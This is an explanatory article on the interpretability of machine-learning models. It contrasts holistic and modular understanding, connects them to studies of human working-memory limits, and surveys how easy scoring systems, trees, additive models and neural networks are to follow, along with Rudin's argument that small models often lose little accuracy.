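# Understanding a whole machine-learning model or only its parts: holistic and modular interpretability and the limits of human comprehension

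## Understanding a whole model and understanding its parts

Interpretability research studies how far people can understand machine-learning models. *Holistic understanding* is one person's grasp of the entire trained model at once. *Modular understanding* is a grasp of single parts of the model and how each affects its predictions. Researchers have defined both terms in several ways that do not fully agree, partly because "understanding the whole model" can mean at least four different abilities.

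People usually ask to understand a model when a good test score is not enough. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that this demand arises because training aims at accurate predictions, while the people who use a model also care about things like ethics and legality, which nobody knows how to write into the training objective. The paper's later magazine version adds an example about accuracy itself. If the only orange objects in the training pictures are basketballs, an image classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

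### How five kinds of model price a flat

A trained model is a program that turns an input into a prediction, using details learned from data instead of written by a programmer. To build a model that prices flats, someone collects records of past sales and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the actual sale prices. A *feature* is one input variable, such as the floor area. A *parameter* is a number inside the model that is set during training. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model can price flats that were not among the examples.

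Take a flat of 80 square metres with three rooms, on the third floor, five kilometres from the city centre. (The prices and weights below are made up.) A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, usually together with a constant:

price = 40,000 + 3,000 × area + 10,000 × rooms + 5,000 × floor − 8,000 × distance

For this flat, the sum is 40,000 + 240,000 + 30,000 + 15,000 − 40,000 = 285,000 euros. The model has five parameters: four weights and the constant.

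A *decision tree* is a branching sequence of questions about features, in which each answer leads to the next question or to a prediction. For example, a tree might check whether the area is below 60 square metres and, if not, whether the centre is less than three kilometres away. If the second answer is also no, the tree predicts a price of 270,000 euros. Training starts with all the past sales in one group and splits them in two by a feature and a cut-off point, as Oregon State University's *Decision Trees* explains, and the new groups can then be split again. The parameters are the cut-off points and the prices at the ends of the branches.

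A *rule list* is an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that fits gives the prediction. For example, a list might predict 750,000 euros if the area is above 120 square metres and the centre is within two kilometres; otherwise, 280,000 if the area is above 70; and otherwise, 160,000. The second rule applies to our flat. Lists this short also occur in serious work. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a list of seven statements, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, that estimates the risk of stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The first statement assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and the last assigns 8.7% to everyone the earlier rules don't cover.

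An *additive model* has one curve per feature, and each curve is free to bend:

price = constant + f₁(area) + f₂(rooms) + f₃(floor) + f₄(distance)

The curve for area might climb steeply up to 90 square metres and then level off. To price the flat, a person reads the height of each curve at the flat's own value and adds the four heights to the constant. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In this plain form, neither model can express an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, a higher floor might add more to the price near the centre, where the view is better. A tree can handle this by splitting on the floor only in the branch for central flats. For additive models, Murdoch and colleagues show a version with an extra term for each pair of features, which a person reads off a heatmap.

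A *neural network* passes the features through layers of small units. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, describe a modest one with four inputs, one for each of our features, two layers of 16 units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the four features by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The units in the second layer do the same with the 16 numbers from the first, and the output unit combines the second layer's 16 numbers into a price. The network therefore has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 weighted connections. In the linear model the number 3,000 applies only to the floor area, whereas in the network the floor area affects the price through 256 routes and mixes with the other three features at the first unit on each route.

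### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton used *transparency* to mean some understanding of how a model works, and considered it at three levels: the entire model, its individual components, and its training algorithm.

*Simulatability* is a property of the entire model. In its strictest form, a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". In Lipton's more practical version, a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The linear model of flat prices easily meets this standard, since it needs only four multiplications and four additions or subtractions. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough to leave little room for disagreement. A tree with a thousand end points may need only ten questions to price any one flat, so a person can easily follow a single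 prediction even though the whole tree is too large to work through. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one on the computation behind a single prediction. No type of model is guaranteed to be simulatable in either sense, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact network.

*Decomposability* requires every part of a model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model to the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. The inputs must also mean something by themselves, which rules out some models that look easy to understand. Suppose the data on flats had "component 1" and "component 2" in place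 of area and rooms, each a blend that a statistical program had computed from forty other columns. A person could still do the arithmetic on paper just as quickly, but a buyer couldn't interpret a weight of 3,000 on component 1.

The condition can even favour neural networks. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as deep networks (networks with many layers), which tend to use raw or lightly processed features. In such cases a person can at least recognise the network's inputs, even if they can't recognise anything the network computes from them.

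Murdoch and colleagues set a looser standard than Lipton for understanding a model's parts. Lipton asks for an explanation of every part, while Murdoch and colleagues count a model as modular if a person can independently interpret some meaningful portion of how it makes predictions. Many models meet only the looser standard.

*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface, meaning how the error varies over all possible settings of the weights, and can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern deep learning. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that practitioners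 "undeniably understand these lines of code". This is compatible with Lipton's point, because people can understand the code without being able to prove how training will turn out. Neither understanding the code nor having such a proof does much to explain why a particular trained model priced a particular flat as it did.

The meaning of *algorithmic transparency* has drifted since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three terms and keeps roughly the old meanings of *simulatability* and *decomposability*, but it uses *algorithmic transparency* to mean that the mathematical path from input to output is open to inspection. By this definition, a method that predicts from the most similar stored examples is transparent because anyone can look the examples up. This definition describes the finished model, whereas Lipton's third level concerned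 how training produces one.

### Molnar's holistic and modular levels

The terms "holistic" and "modular" come from the section *Scope of Interpretability* in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Citing Lipton, Molnar defined global, holistic interpretability as a person's ability to comprehend the whole model at once, including which features matter and what interactions occur among them. This takes more than Lipton's pencil-and-paper exercise, because the person needs the trained model, knowledge of the algorithm and the data. Molnar judged it very hard to achieve in practice because more than a handful of parameters probably will not fit in short-term memory.

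Global interpretability on a modular level concerns only how parts of a model influence its predictions. In a linear model, the parts are the weights, together with the distribution of the features. In a decision tree, they are the splits, each defined by a feature and a cut-off point, and the predictions at the leaves. Molnar's example is naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that gives each feature its own weight. A person can easily understand one of these weights, even when the model has several hundred, too many to hold in mind at once. Molnar cautioned that few models can be interpreted at the level of single parameters, and that even in a linear model the meaning of each weight depends on the other features present, so a model of house prices can give the number of rooms a negative weight.

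The third edition, which Molnar last updated in March 2025, drops this pair of terms from its overview. A new chapter, *Methods Overview*, sorts approaches to interpretable models by how much of the model a person can interpret. The first category is models that are *entirely interpretable*. Molnar's examples are a small decision tree and a linear model without too many coefficients, but he adds that the label suits only the simplest models, "if at all". The second is models with interpretable *parts*. A person can still read single coefficients in a regression with hundreds of features, or inspect one rule in a huge list. The third is models of which only the *predictions* are interpretable. Molnar's example is an image classifier that finds the most similar stored pictures and returns their most common label. Those pictures explain the prediction completely, but a person who has seen them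 still knows almost nothing about what the classifier will do with the next image.

The earlier edition treated holistic understanding as a separate level, hard to reach but still a goal. The revision places it at the far end of a scale, and Molnar doubts that any model belongs there. The change also makes room for a model that a person can understand only one case at a time.

### Global and local understanding

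Interpretability also differs in how many inputs it covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern galaxy formation, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for one decision, such as why a loan application was rejected. They expect global interpretability to matter for science and for detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter when someone needs a justification. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses slightly different definitions, in which global interpretability covers an entire trained model "including all decision paths", and local interpretability covers one input and small deviations from it.

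Local understanding is often easier because it only has to cover small changes around one case. In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example of an apartment of 100 square metres. Across the whole market, price may follow size along a complicated curve. But if a person only wants to know what happens to the price when this apartment grows or shrinks by ten square metres, a straight line has a fair chance of describing it well enough.

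Whether an explanation is global is independent of whether it covers the whole model, though the two are easily confused. The linear model's weight of 3,000 on floor area applies to every flat it prices, so someone who understands that weight has global understanding of one small part. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) likewise classifies both studies of individual neurons and studies of the entire model as global explanation. Conversely, someone who works through all 336 weights of the little network for our flat has used the entire model to understand a single case. "Global" has a third use in *Methods Overview*, whose global methods describe how a model behaves on average across a dataset. Averages can hide differences between cases: if an extra room raises the price of large flats and lowers the price of small ones, its average effect may be close to zero.

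### Four senses of understanding the whole model

Even when we consider only the entire model and all inputs, what counts as understanding is still ambiguous. Lipton's and Molnar's descriptions of the whole-model level combine several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

One is *picturing the model's shape*. With area as the only feature, a linear model is a straight line on a sheet of paper. With area and distance, it is a tilted plane above a tabletop. With five features, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface in more dimensions than anyone can see, and Molnar argued that nobody can really picture it. Even the four-feature formula for flat prices, which a schoolchild could apply, fails this standard. The standard is arguably too severe, because a person who knows that the surface is flat, and knows from the weights how steeply it rises in each direction, loses little by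 not seeing it.

A person can meet Lipton's practical version of simulatability, *stepping through the calculations*, without much insight. At ten seconds per multiplication, working through the 336 weights of the small network with a calculator takes just under an hour. The person gets the correct price but most likely has no idea why it is not 20,000 euros higher. Lillicrap and Kording described the same problem in 2019 for networks with millions of weights. They had every weight and elementary operation and could compute anything they liked about the network's internal workings, but beyond pointing to those weights and operations, they could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

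A third ability, *predicting the outputs*, needs no calculation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing it with an experiment they called *forward simulation*. A person sees an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related task, *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. An estate agent who has watched the model price a few hundred flats might do well at the first task without having seen any of the model's weights. But the agent might also do well just by knowing the market, because a good model's predictions are close to real prices. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), whose user tests gathered over 2,100 responses, dealt with this problem by balancing cases where the model was right against cases where it was wrong, so that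 guessing the true answer gave no advantage. It also kept the explained examples separate from the test cases.

Finally, a person can *know what each part does*, which is modular understanding of every part. Merry and colleagues argue that this does not add up to holistic understanding, because how the parts combine needs its own explanation. A person may know that one part of a medical model turns age into a risk factor and that another does the same for blood pressure, but not know whether the model adds the two factors or multiplies them. For a linear model with five features, the missing explanation is simply that the five things add up. With 10,000 features, the same explanation is still true, but it explains nothing to most audiences. Merry and colleagues see a solution if the features fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory values and medications, which a person can first understand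 one by one and then put together, though 10,000 arbitrary features may have no such groups.

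## How much a person can hold in mind at once

Molnar doubted that anyone understands a whole model, mainly because he thought short-term memory probably can't hold more than a handful of parameters. Psychologists have measured such limits for decades, mostly with tones, word lists and coloured squares, and the best-known estimates are seven and four items. How far these estimates apply to models depends on what people had to do in the experiments.

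### Miller's seven

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed three kinds of experiment that repeatedly produced a number near seven. In the first, people heard a tone and had to say which of several tones it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. People could reliably tell apart about six pitches, five degrees of loudness and four degrees of saltiness. The average across all the quantities for which Miller had data was about 6.5. In the second, a pattern of dots appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second, and people reported the number without error up to five or six dots. In the third, which measured memory span, people heard a list at one item per second and could repeat back about nine binary digits or five short English words.

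Miller thought it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the limit on judgment and the limit on memory as the same. A *bit* is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can repeat about seven digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they could repeat only two or three of the words, but they can repeat about five. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits how well people judge tones, while the number of items limits what they remember, almost regardless of how much information each item contains. He called these items *chunks*. He suspected that the number seven recurred only by coincidence.

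Only the memory span has much to do with holding the parts of a model in mind, and Miller spent a good part of the paper on how people stretch it. In one experiment he described, Sidney Smith practised translating groups of binary digits into single larger digits. With groups of three, 101 becomes 5 and 100 becomes 4. Smith could remember 12 of these translated digits, or 36 binary digits, and with longer groups he reached about 40 binary digits. Twenty other people, who had studied a translation scheme for five or ten minutes, also improved, but by less than their span for the translated digits would predict. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or a person loses part of the next group while still working on the last one.

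### Cowan's four

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued that the usual memory span overstates what people can hold in mind, because they group items and silently repeat them. Someone who recalls eight items may be repeating five of them and attending to only three. Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters *fbicbsibmirs* are twelve chunks to someone who sees no pattern, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

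To find the limit without such help, Cowan collected studies that made grouping and repetition difficult. In some, people saw more items than they could repeat in the time available. In others, they said one word over and over while the items appeared. People remembered three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. Cowan left out tasks in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can report a few items, then look again and memorize more. This exclusion makes sense for measuring memory, but a person studying a model usually has it on screen.

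Psychologists still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, cite estimates from about three to about eight, depending on the task. A common test briefly shows a set of coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and the person says whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose the person remembers k of the N squares and guesses about the others, with an even chance of being right. The share of correct answers is then k/N + ½ × (1 − k/N), both when the square has changed (call this share H) and when it hasn't (call it C). The two shares add up to 1 + k/N, which gives Cowan's formula for capacity:

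k = N × (H + C − 1)

For example, a person who sees eight squares and answers 75% of both kinds of question correctly has a capacity of 8 × 0.5 = 4.

Morra and colleagues compared this test with one that researchers often cite for a limit near seven. In that test, people first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as the color red or a square shape. They then see figures with up to eight of these features and have to press all the matching keys. The capacity estimates averaged one unit higher than in the test with briefly shown squares, and people who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. The researchers concluded that both tests measure the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it to carry out the procedure in the squares test. If so, a person who works through a model also needs some capacity to remember what to do next.

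### Halford's experiment with graphs

A person can remember several things without seeing how they relate. In a comment printed with Cowan's article, Halford, Phillips and Wilson noted that holding the numbers 7 and 4 in mind is different from adding them. They claimed that adults can typically process one relation among four things at a time, however complex each thing is. The proportion 4/2 = 6/3 is such a relation, since any three of the numbers determine the fourth.

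Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, looked for this limit using bar graphs of statistical interactions. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this type of data. Each problem paired a graph of fictitious data on an everyday topic with an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete to match the graph. One description began with people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then covered how this preference differs between chocolate and carrot cakes.

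The cake example is a two-way interaction, and flat prices can show one too. Suppose that a flat on a high floor costs 10,000 euros more than one on a low floor in buildings with a lift, and 10,000 euros less in buildings without one. Someone who looks only at the floor will find an average effect of zero and conclude that the floor doesn't matter. To see the interaction, they have to compare the price difference between floors in buildings with a lift to the same difference in buildings without one. In a three-way interaction, the result of that comparison also depends on a third variable, such as whether the flat is near the centre. All the variables in the experiment had two values, so a two-way interaction takes four bars to show, a three-way interaction eight, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32.

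A person can learn a list of twelve words as three groups of four, because each group is correct whatever the others contain. Interactions are hard to split up this way. An answer based on only some of the variables may be wrong, as it is for the person who looks only at the floor, so the number of variables determines how much a person must consider together. A model's prediction can also depend on several features jointly, which makes the experiment more relevant to models than studies of memory for lists. Participants could also refer to the graphs, much as someone studying a model can refer to the model.

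More variables normally mean more bars and more text, which could in themselves slow people down. The researchers therefore compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which together also have eight bars, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press statement about the study, their confidence dropped as well, and at the four-way level they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned in the statement that an overloaded worker may simplify the task without taking everything into account, and so make the wrong decision.

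This was one small study with one type of problem, though the participants' experience makes it unlikely that they couldn't read the graphs. The descriptions even did some chunking for them, by treating the difference between two bars as a single "preference". Their chance performance suggests that they couldn't grasp the relation among all five variables directly, but a person with paper and enough time could still calculate the size of the five-way interaction. The person would subtract the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and so on until one number was left. This would take 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

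### Missing a relation among four bars

People can fail at comparisons well below Halford's limit if nothing directs them to the right one. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable. In one with only four bars, a child became shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. When the child's two bars stood apart, 44% of viewers missed this, but nobody missed it when the bars were next to each other. Similarly, 58% of viewers overlooked that a phone battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls, compared with 32% when the bars were arranged to favour that comparison.

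Four bars are within most estimates of memory capacity, but they form six pairs to compare, and Boger and Franconeri suggest that people may process only one relation at a time. The viewers didn't know what to look for, so the experiment measures what people notice, not the most they can understand. That may be the more realistic test for someone inspecting a model. A surprising relation between two weights is easy to overlook even in a model with only four weights, and a better layout can make it much easier to notice.

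### The argument from memory

None of these experiments used a machine-learning model. To get from them to the conclusion that large models are beyond holistic understanding takes an argument with three premises:

1. To grasp a model as a whole, a person must hold all its parts in mind together.
2. People can hold about four chunks in mind.
3. A model with more than a handful of parameters has more independent parts than that.

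If all three are true, nobody can grasp such a model as a whole.

The second premise is the most secure. Whether a person can hold four or seven items in mind matters for the linear model of flat prices, which has five parameters, but hardly matters for a model with hundreds.

The first premise is true by definition if holistic understanding means contemplating the entire model at once, as in Lipton's strictest form of simulatability. It is false if understanding means stepping through the calculations. To price a flat with the linear formula, a person needs the running total, the next weight and the value it applies to, and can forget each weight after using it. The small neural network with 336 weights takes much longer, but a person who writes down the intermediate results doesn't have to hold more items in mind at any one moment. Without paper, remembering those results would leave less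 room for everything else. Cowan mentions that people can also recall more digits if they are trained to store some of them on their fingers.

A person can know something without holding all of it in mind at once. Cowan describes an experiment in which people spent six minutes naming as many members of a category as they could. They answered in clusters of about four but kept producing new clusters. Someone could know a large model in this way, recalling one part after another, but would still have trouble with any question that depends on many parts together.

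The weakest part of the argument is the third premise, which treats each parameter as a chunk. In research that Cowan cites, expert chess players hold larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. Cowan thought that people can combine only about four items into a new chunk at a time, but that the new chunk then counts as one item, so chunks can in theory grow indefinitely. A doctor may remember twenty weights in a medical model as "the signs of kidney failure, all of which raise the risk". The number of chunks therefore depends on the reader as well as the model, and nobody can work it out from the parameter count. Psychologists have trouble counting chunks even in memory experiments, and *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) calls this a continuing issue.

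But chunking has limits. A three-digit weight carries about 10 bits, so the small network's 336 weights carry about 3,360 bits, more than eighty times what Smith could repeat after practice. A person might memorize the weights over several weeks, as people memorize long poems, and still not understand the network. Larger chunks also hide their parts. Someone who has merged distance and street noise into "location" has to separate them again to see that a higher floor helps only on noisy streets. Complex items may also take up more room in memory than simple ones. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* cites research in which people remembered simple shapes better than detailed ones, so one curve with many bends could be harder to hold in mind than one weight.

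Molnar's point that nobody can picture a linear model with five features doesn't depend on how many chunks a person can hold in mind. Halford's remark in the University of Queensland statement, that four dimensions are the most humans can conceive of, sounds similar but concerns variables that a person must relate to one another. A plain linear model has no interactions, so a person can consider the effects one at a time and add them up, which Halford's task prevented. Molnar's point therefore rules out picturing the model, but not the other ways a person might understand it.

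A narrower version of the argument still holds: a person probably can't grasp a relation at once, even with the model in front of them, if the prediction depends jointly on five or more features and they have no familiar concept that covers the combination. Features matter jointly in this sense when no smaller group of them gives the right answer. The person can still calculate the prediction or study the relation in stages. This version sets no maximum number of parameters. A linear model with fifty weights may contain no such relation, while a decision tree that splits on five yes-or-no features can contain one with only 32 leaves.

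## Which models one person can follow, and what accuracy that costs

Whether one person can follow a model depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton's point that long rule lists can be harder to follow than a compact neural network also applies to large linear models and deep decision trees, although people often call all three types interpretable and neural networks black boxes. Keeping a model small may make its predictions worse.

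### Total size and the work behind one prediction

Lipton's two measures of size, the total size of a model and the computation behind one prediction, can differ greatly. In a full decision tree of depth 10, the number of splits doubles at each level, from one at the top to 512 at the tenth, which makes 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves. A person using the tree to price a flat goes through only ten of these splits, one per level. An eleventh level would roughly double the size of the tree but add only one split to each prediction.

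In a linear model, the two measures, total size and work per prediction, are nearly the same. A model with 500 features has 500 weights, and every prediction uses all of them. A neural network with five inputs, one layer of three units and one output is much smaller. Each of the three units has five weights and a constant, and the output unit has three weights and a constant, which makes 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 parameters. One prediction takes 18 multiplications, or about three minutes with a calculator at ten seconds each. This network is smaller than the linear model by both measures, as Lipton's claim requires. The tree is far larger than the network in total but takes less work per prediction.

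*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for several families of models and calls the two measures global and local complexity. The table below applies this distinction to made-up examples.

| Example | Whole model | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system with 5 terms | 5 point values | 5 checks and a sum |
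| Neural network with 5 inputs and 3 hidden units | 22 parameters | 18 multiplications |
| Additive model with 20 features and 10 steps per curve | 200 heights | 20 readings and a sum |
| Linear model with 500 features | 500 weights | 500 multiplications |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons |
| Nearest neighbours with 10,000 stored flats and 4 features | 40,000 feature values | 10,000 distances, then a vote |
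| Ensemble of 500 full trees of depth 6 | 31,500 splits and 32,000 leaves | 3,000 comparisons |

These counts describe the models only. Finding out where people actually lose track takes experiments.

### From scoring systems to neural networks

A *sparse* linear model has few non-zero weights. With five, a person can follow any prediction and keep the whole formula in mind. With fifty, a person can still work out a prediction in less than ten minutes on a calculator, but hardly anyone can keep all the weights in mind. People therefore lose their grasp of the whole model before they lose the ability to follow single predictions. Even with many weights, each prediction can take little work if most features are zero for any given input. A spam filter may have a weight for each of 10,000 words, but a person checking a ten-word message needs only the weights of those ten words.

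A *scoring system* is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, or points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Three of its five terms concern prior arrests and add a point each. An age of 18 to 24 at release adds another point, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50.0%, and the highest possible score of 4 corresponds to a risk of 95.3%. A person can do the arithmetic mentally and could memorize the whole model. Of all the model classes here, scoring systems come closest to allowing holistic understanding, but only while the list of terms stays short.

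*Short decision trees* also fit on a card. A tree of depth three has at most seven splits and eight leaves. A tree of depth six can have 63 splits, too many to survey at once, but a single prediction is hardly any harder to follow because it passes through at most six of them.

*Rule lists* lack this advantage. Guidotti and colleagues measure the local complexity of a rule model by the number of conditions in the rule that applies. For an ordered list, this count is too low, because a rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. Someone who uses the last of 100 rules must first reject the other 99. A long list is therefore hard to survey and can be slow to use, although cases that match an early rule remain easy.

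*Naive Bayes* behaves much like a linear model. For each possible class, a person looks up one factor per feature and multiplies the factors together. This is easy with ten features but tedious with several hundred. The method treats the features as independent within each class, so if two features carry the same information, it counts that information twice.

A *nearest-neighbour* model predicts from the most similar stored examples. In an example with synthetic data from Guidotti and colleagues, four of the five patients most similar to a new patient in lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide do not have Covid, so the model predicts no Covid. Anyone can check this vote, but checking that these are the five most similar patients means calculating the distance to every stored patient. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* argues that a person can in principle understand the behaviour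 of such a model on all inputs by examining the stored examples. In practice, this is not possible with thousands of examples, and even a small number is hard to keep in view at once. With many features, it also becomes hard to see why two cases count as similar.

*Additive models* stay readable at larger sizes. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, point out that a person can see the entire model as a set of two-dimensional graphs, one per feature. Software usually divides each feature into intervals, which turns its curve into steps, and a penalty on the number of steps keeps it simple. With 20 features, a person can still estimate the price of a flat by reading one height from each graph and adding them up, but seeing all 20 graphs doesn't mean they can keep them all in mind. A heatmap for every pair of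 features would add 190 more plots and make even one prediction laborious to follow.

*Tree ensembles* fail on both measures. Leo Breiman, who invented a type of ensemble called a random forest, wrote that doctors could not interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together". Rudin (2025) quotes the remark with approval in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Each tree may be short enough to read, but a prediction depends on all of them, and answering questions about their combined output can be hard even for a computer. The one exception is an ensemble whose trees have only one split each, which *Methods Overview* describes as close to an additive model. Each tree depends on a single feature, so all the trees that split on floor area add up to one staircase-shaped graph for floor area. Five hundred such trees with four features reduce to four graphs.

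With *neural networks*, people lose track of what the intermediate steps mean before they lose the ability to do the arithmetic. A person can calculate the output of the 22-parameter network in a few minutes, but each of the three intermediate numbers combines all five inputs and usually doesn't represent anything we can name. In larger networks, a person can't even do the calculation. *Methods Overview* notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. One million of them, at ten seconds each, would take nearly four months without a break.

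### Finding the best small model

If a small model predicts badly, the reason may be that no good model of that size exists, or that the training algorithm failed to find it. Older tree algorithms, such as CART from 1984, are *greedy*, meaning they choose the split that helps most immediately and never reconsider it. Suppose flats sell quickly if they are on a high floor with a lift or on a low floor without one, and slowly otherwise, and that all four combinations are equally common. Splitting by floor alone or by lift alone leaves half quick and half slow sales on each side. A greedy algorithm therefore measures no benefit from either split, although three splits together would sort every flat correctly. It may then split on irrelevant features and produce a large tree. Rudin wrote in 2018 that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would do equally well.

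The alternative is to look for the best model as a whole. Rudin states the goal as minimising

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size may be the number of leaves or rules, and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with five leaves and 20% errors then scores 0.25 and beats a tree with 15 leaves and 15% errors, which scores 0.30.

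This problem is hard because there are so many candidates. For scoring systems, Rudin describes a version in which each feature can receive any whole number of points from −10 to 10. With only ten features, that already gives 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible systems. Rounding the weights of an ordinary model is quicker but tends to lose accuracy, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adjusting a scoring system by hand. Newer algorithms use mathematical results to discard most candidates without testing them. One of these, RiskSLIM, can find the best scoring system, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of features. Another, CORELS, took less than a minute to find a provably optimal rule list for data on arrests in Broward County, Florida:

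1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In the 2025 paper, Rudin claims "a world of difference" between a CART tree and an optimised one. The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives this claim little support. It compared ordinary greedy trees with GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees. GOSDT's trees were significantly smaller, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. The lower accuracy is partly due to the settings, which imposed a size penalty of at least 0.01 and so ruled out larger trees that might have predicted better. The clearest benefit of the search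 was smaller trees with similar accuracy, which still helps anyone who has to read them.

### Rudin's case that small models lose little

Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In passages from 2001 that Rudin quotes, he wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin called it a myth that such a trade-off *necessarily* exists. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and incomes. She argued that on such data, deep neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression (a linear model that predicts probabilities) or short rule lists, once the data has been prepared well.

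Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, across many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. The three-rule CORELS list is also about as accurate on the Broward County data as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending and that draws on more than 130 factors. This comparison is less relevant because experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin notes that it might well be interpretable if the company published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that three rules can match the best complex model.

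Credit scoring provides a more direct comparison between interpretable models and black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the competition's data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at FICO, described an earlier case in his 2001 reply to Breiman's essay. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which had 2,000 connection weights, on test data. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm.

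Hoadley also found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower performed equally well, which supports Rudin's view that extra complexity often doesn't improve performance. But even 27 characteristics are far more than the handful Molnar thought a person could hold in mind. A scorecard of that length is easy to apply and check line by line, so it gives good modular understanding, but hardly anyone could grasp it as a whole.

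Small models can also improve accuracy in ways that tests on a fixed dataset don't measure. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Small models also require fewer entries, which reduces the chance of a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

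### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a mathematical reason to expect accurate small models. Breiman used the name *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently, for the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in some class whose error on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

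Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

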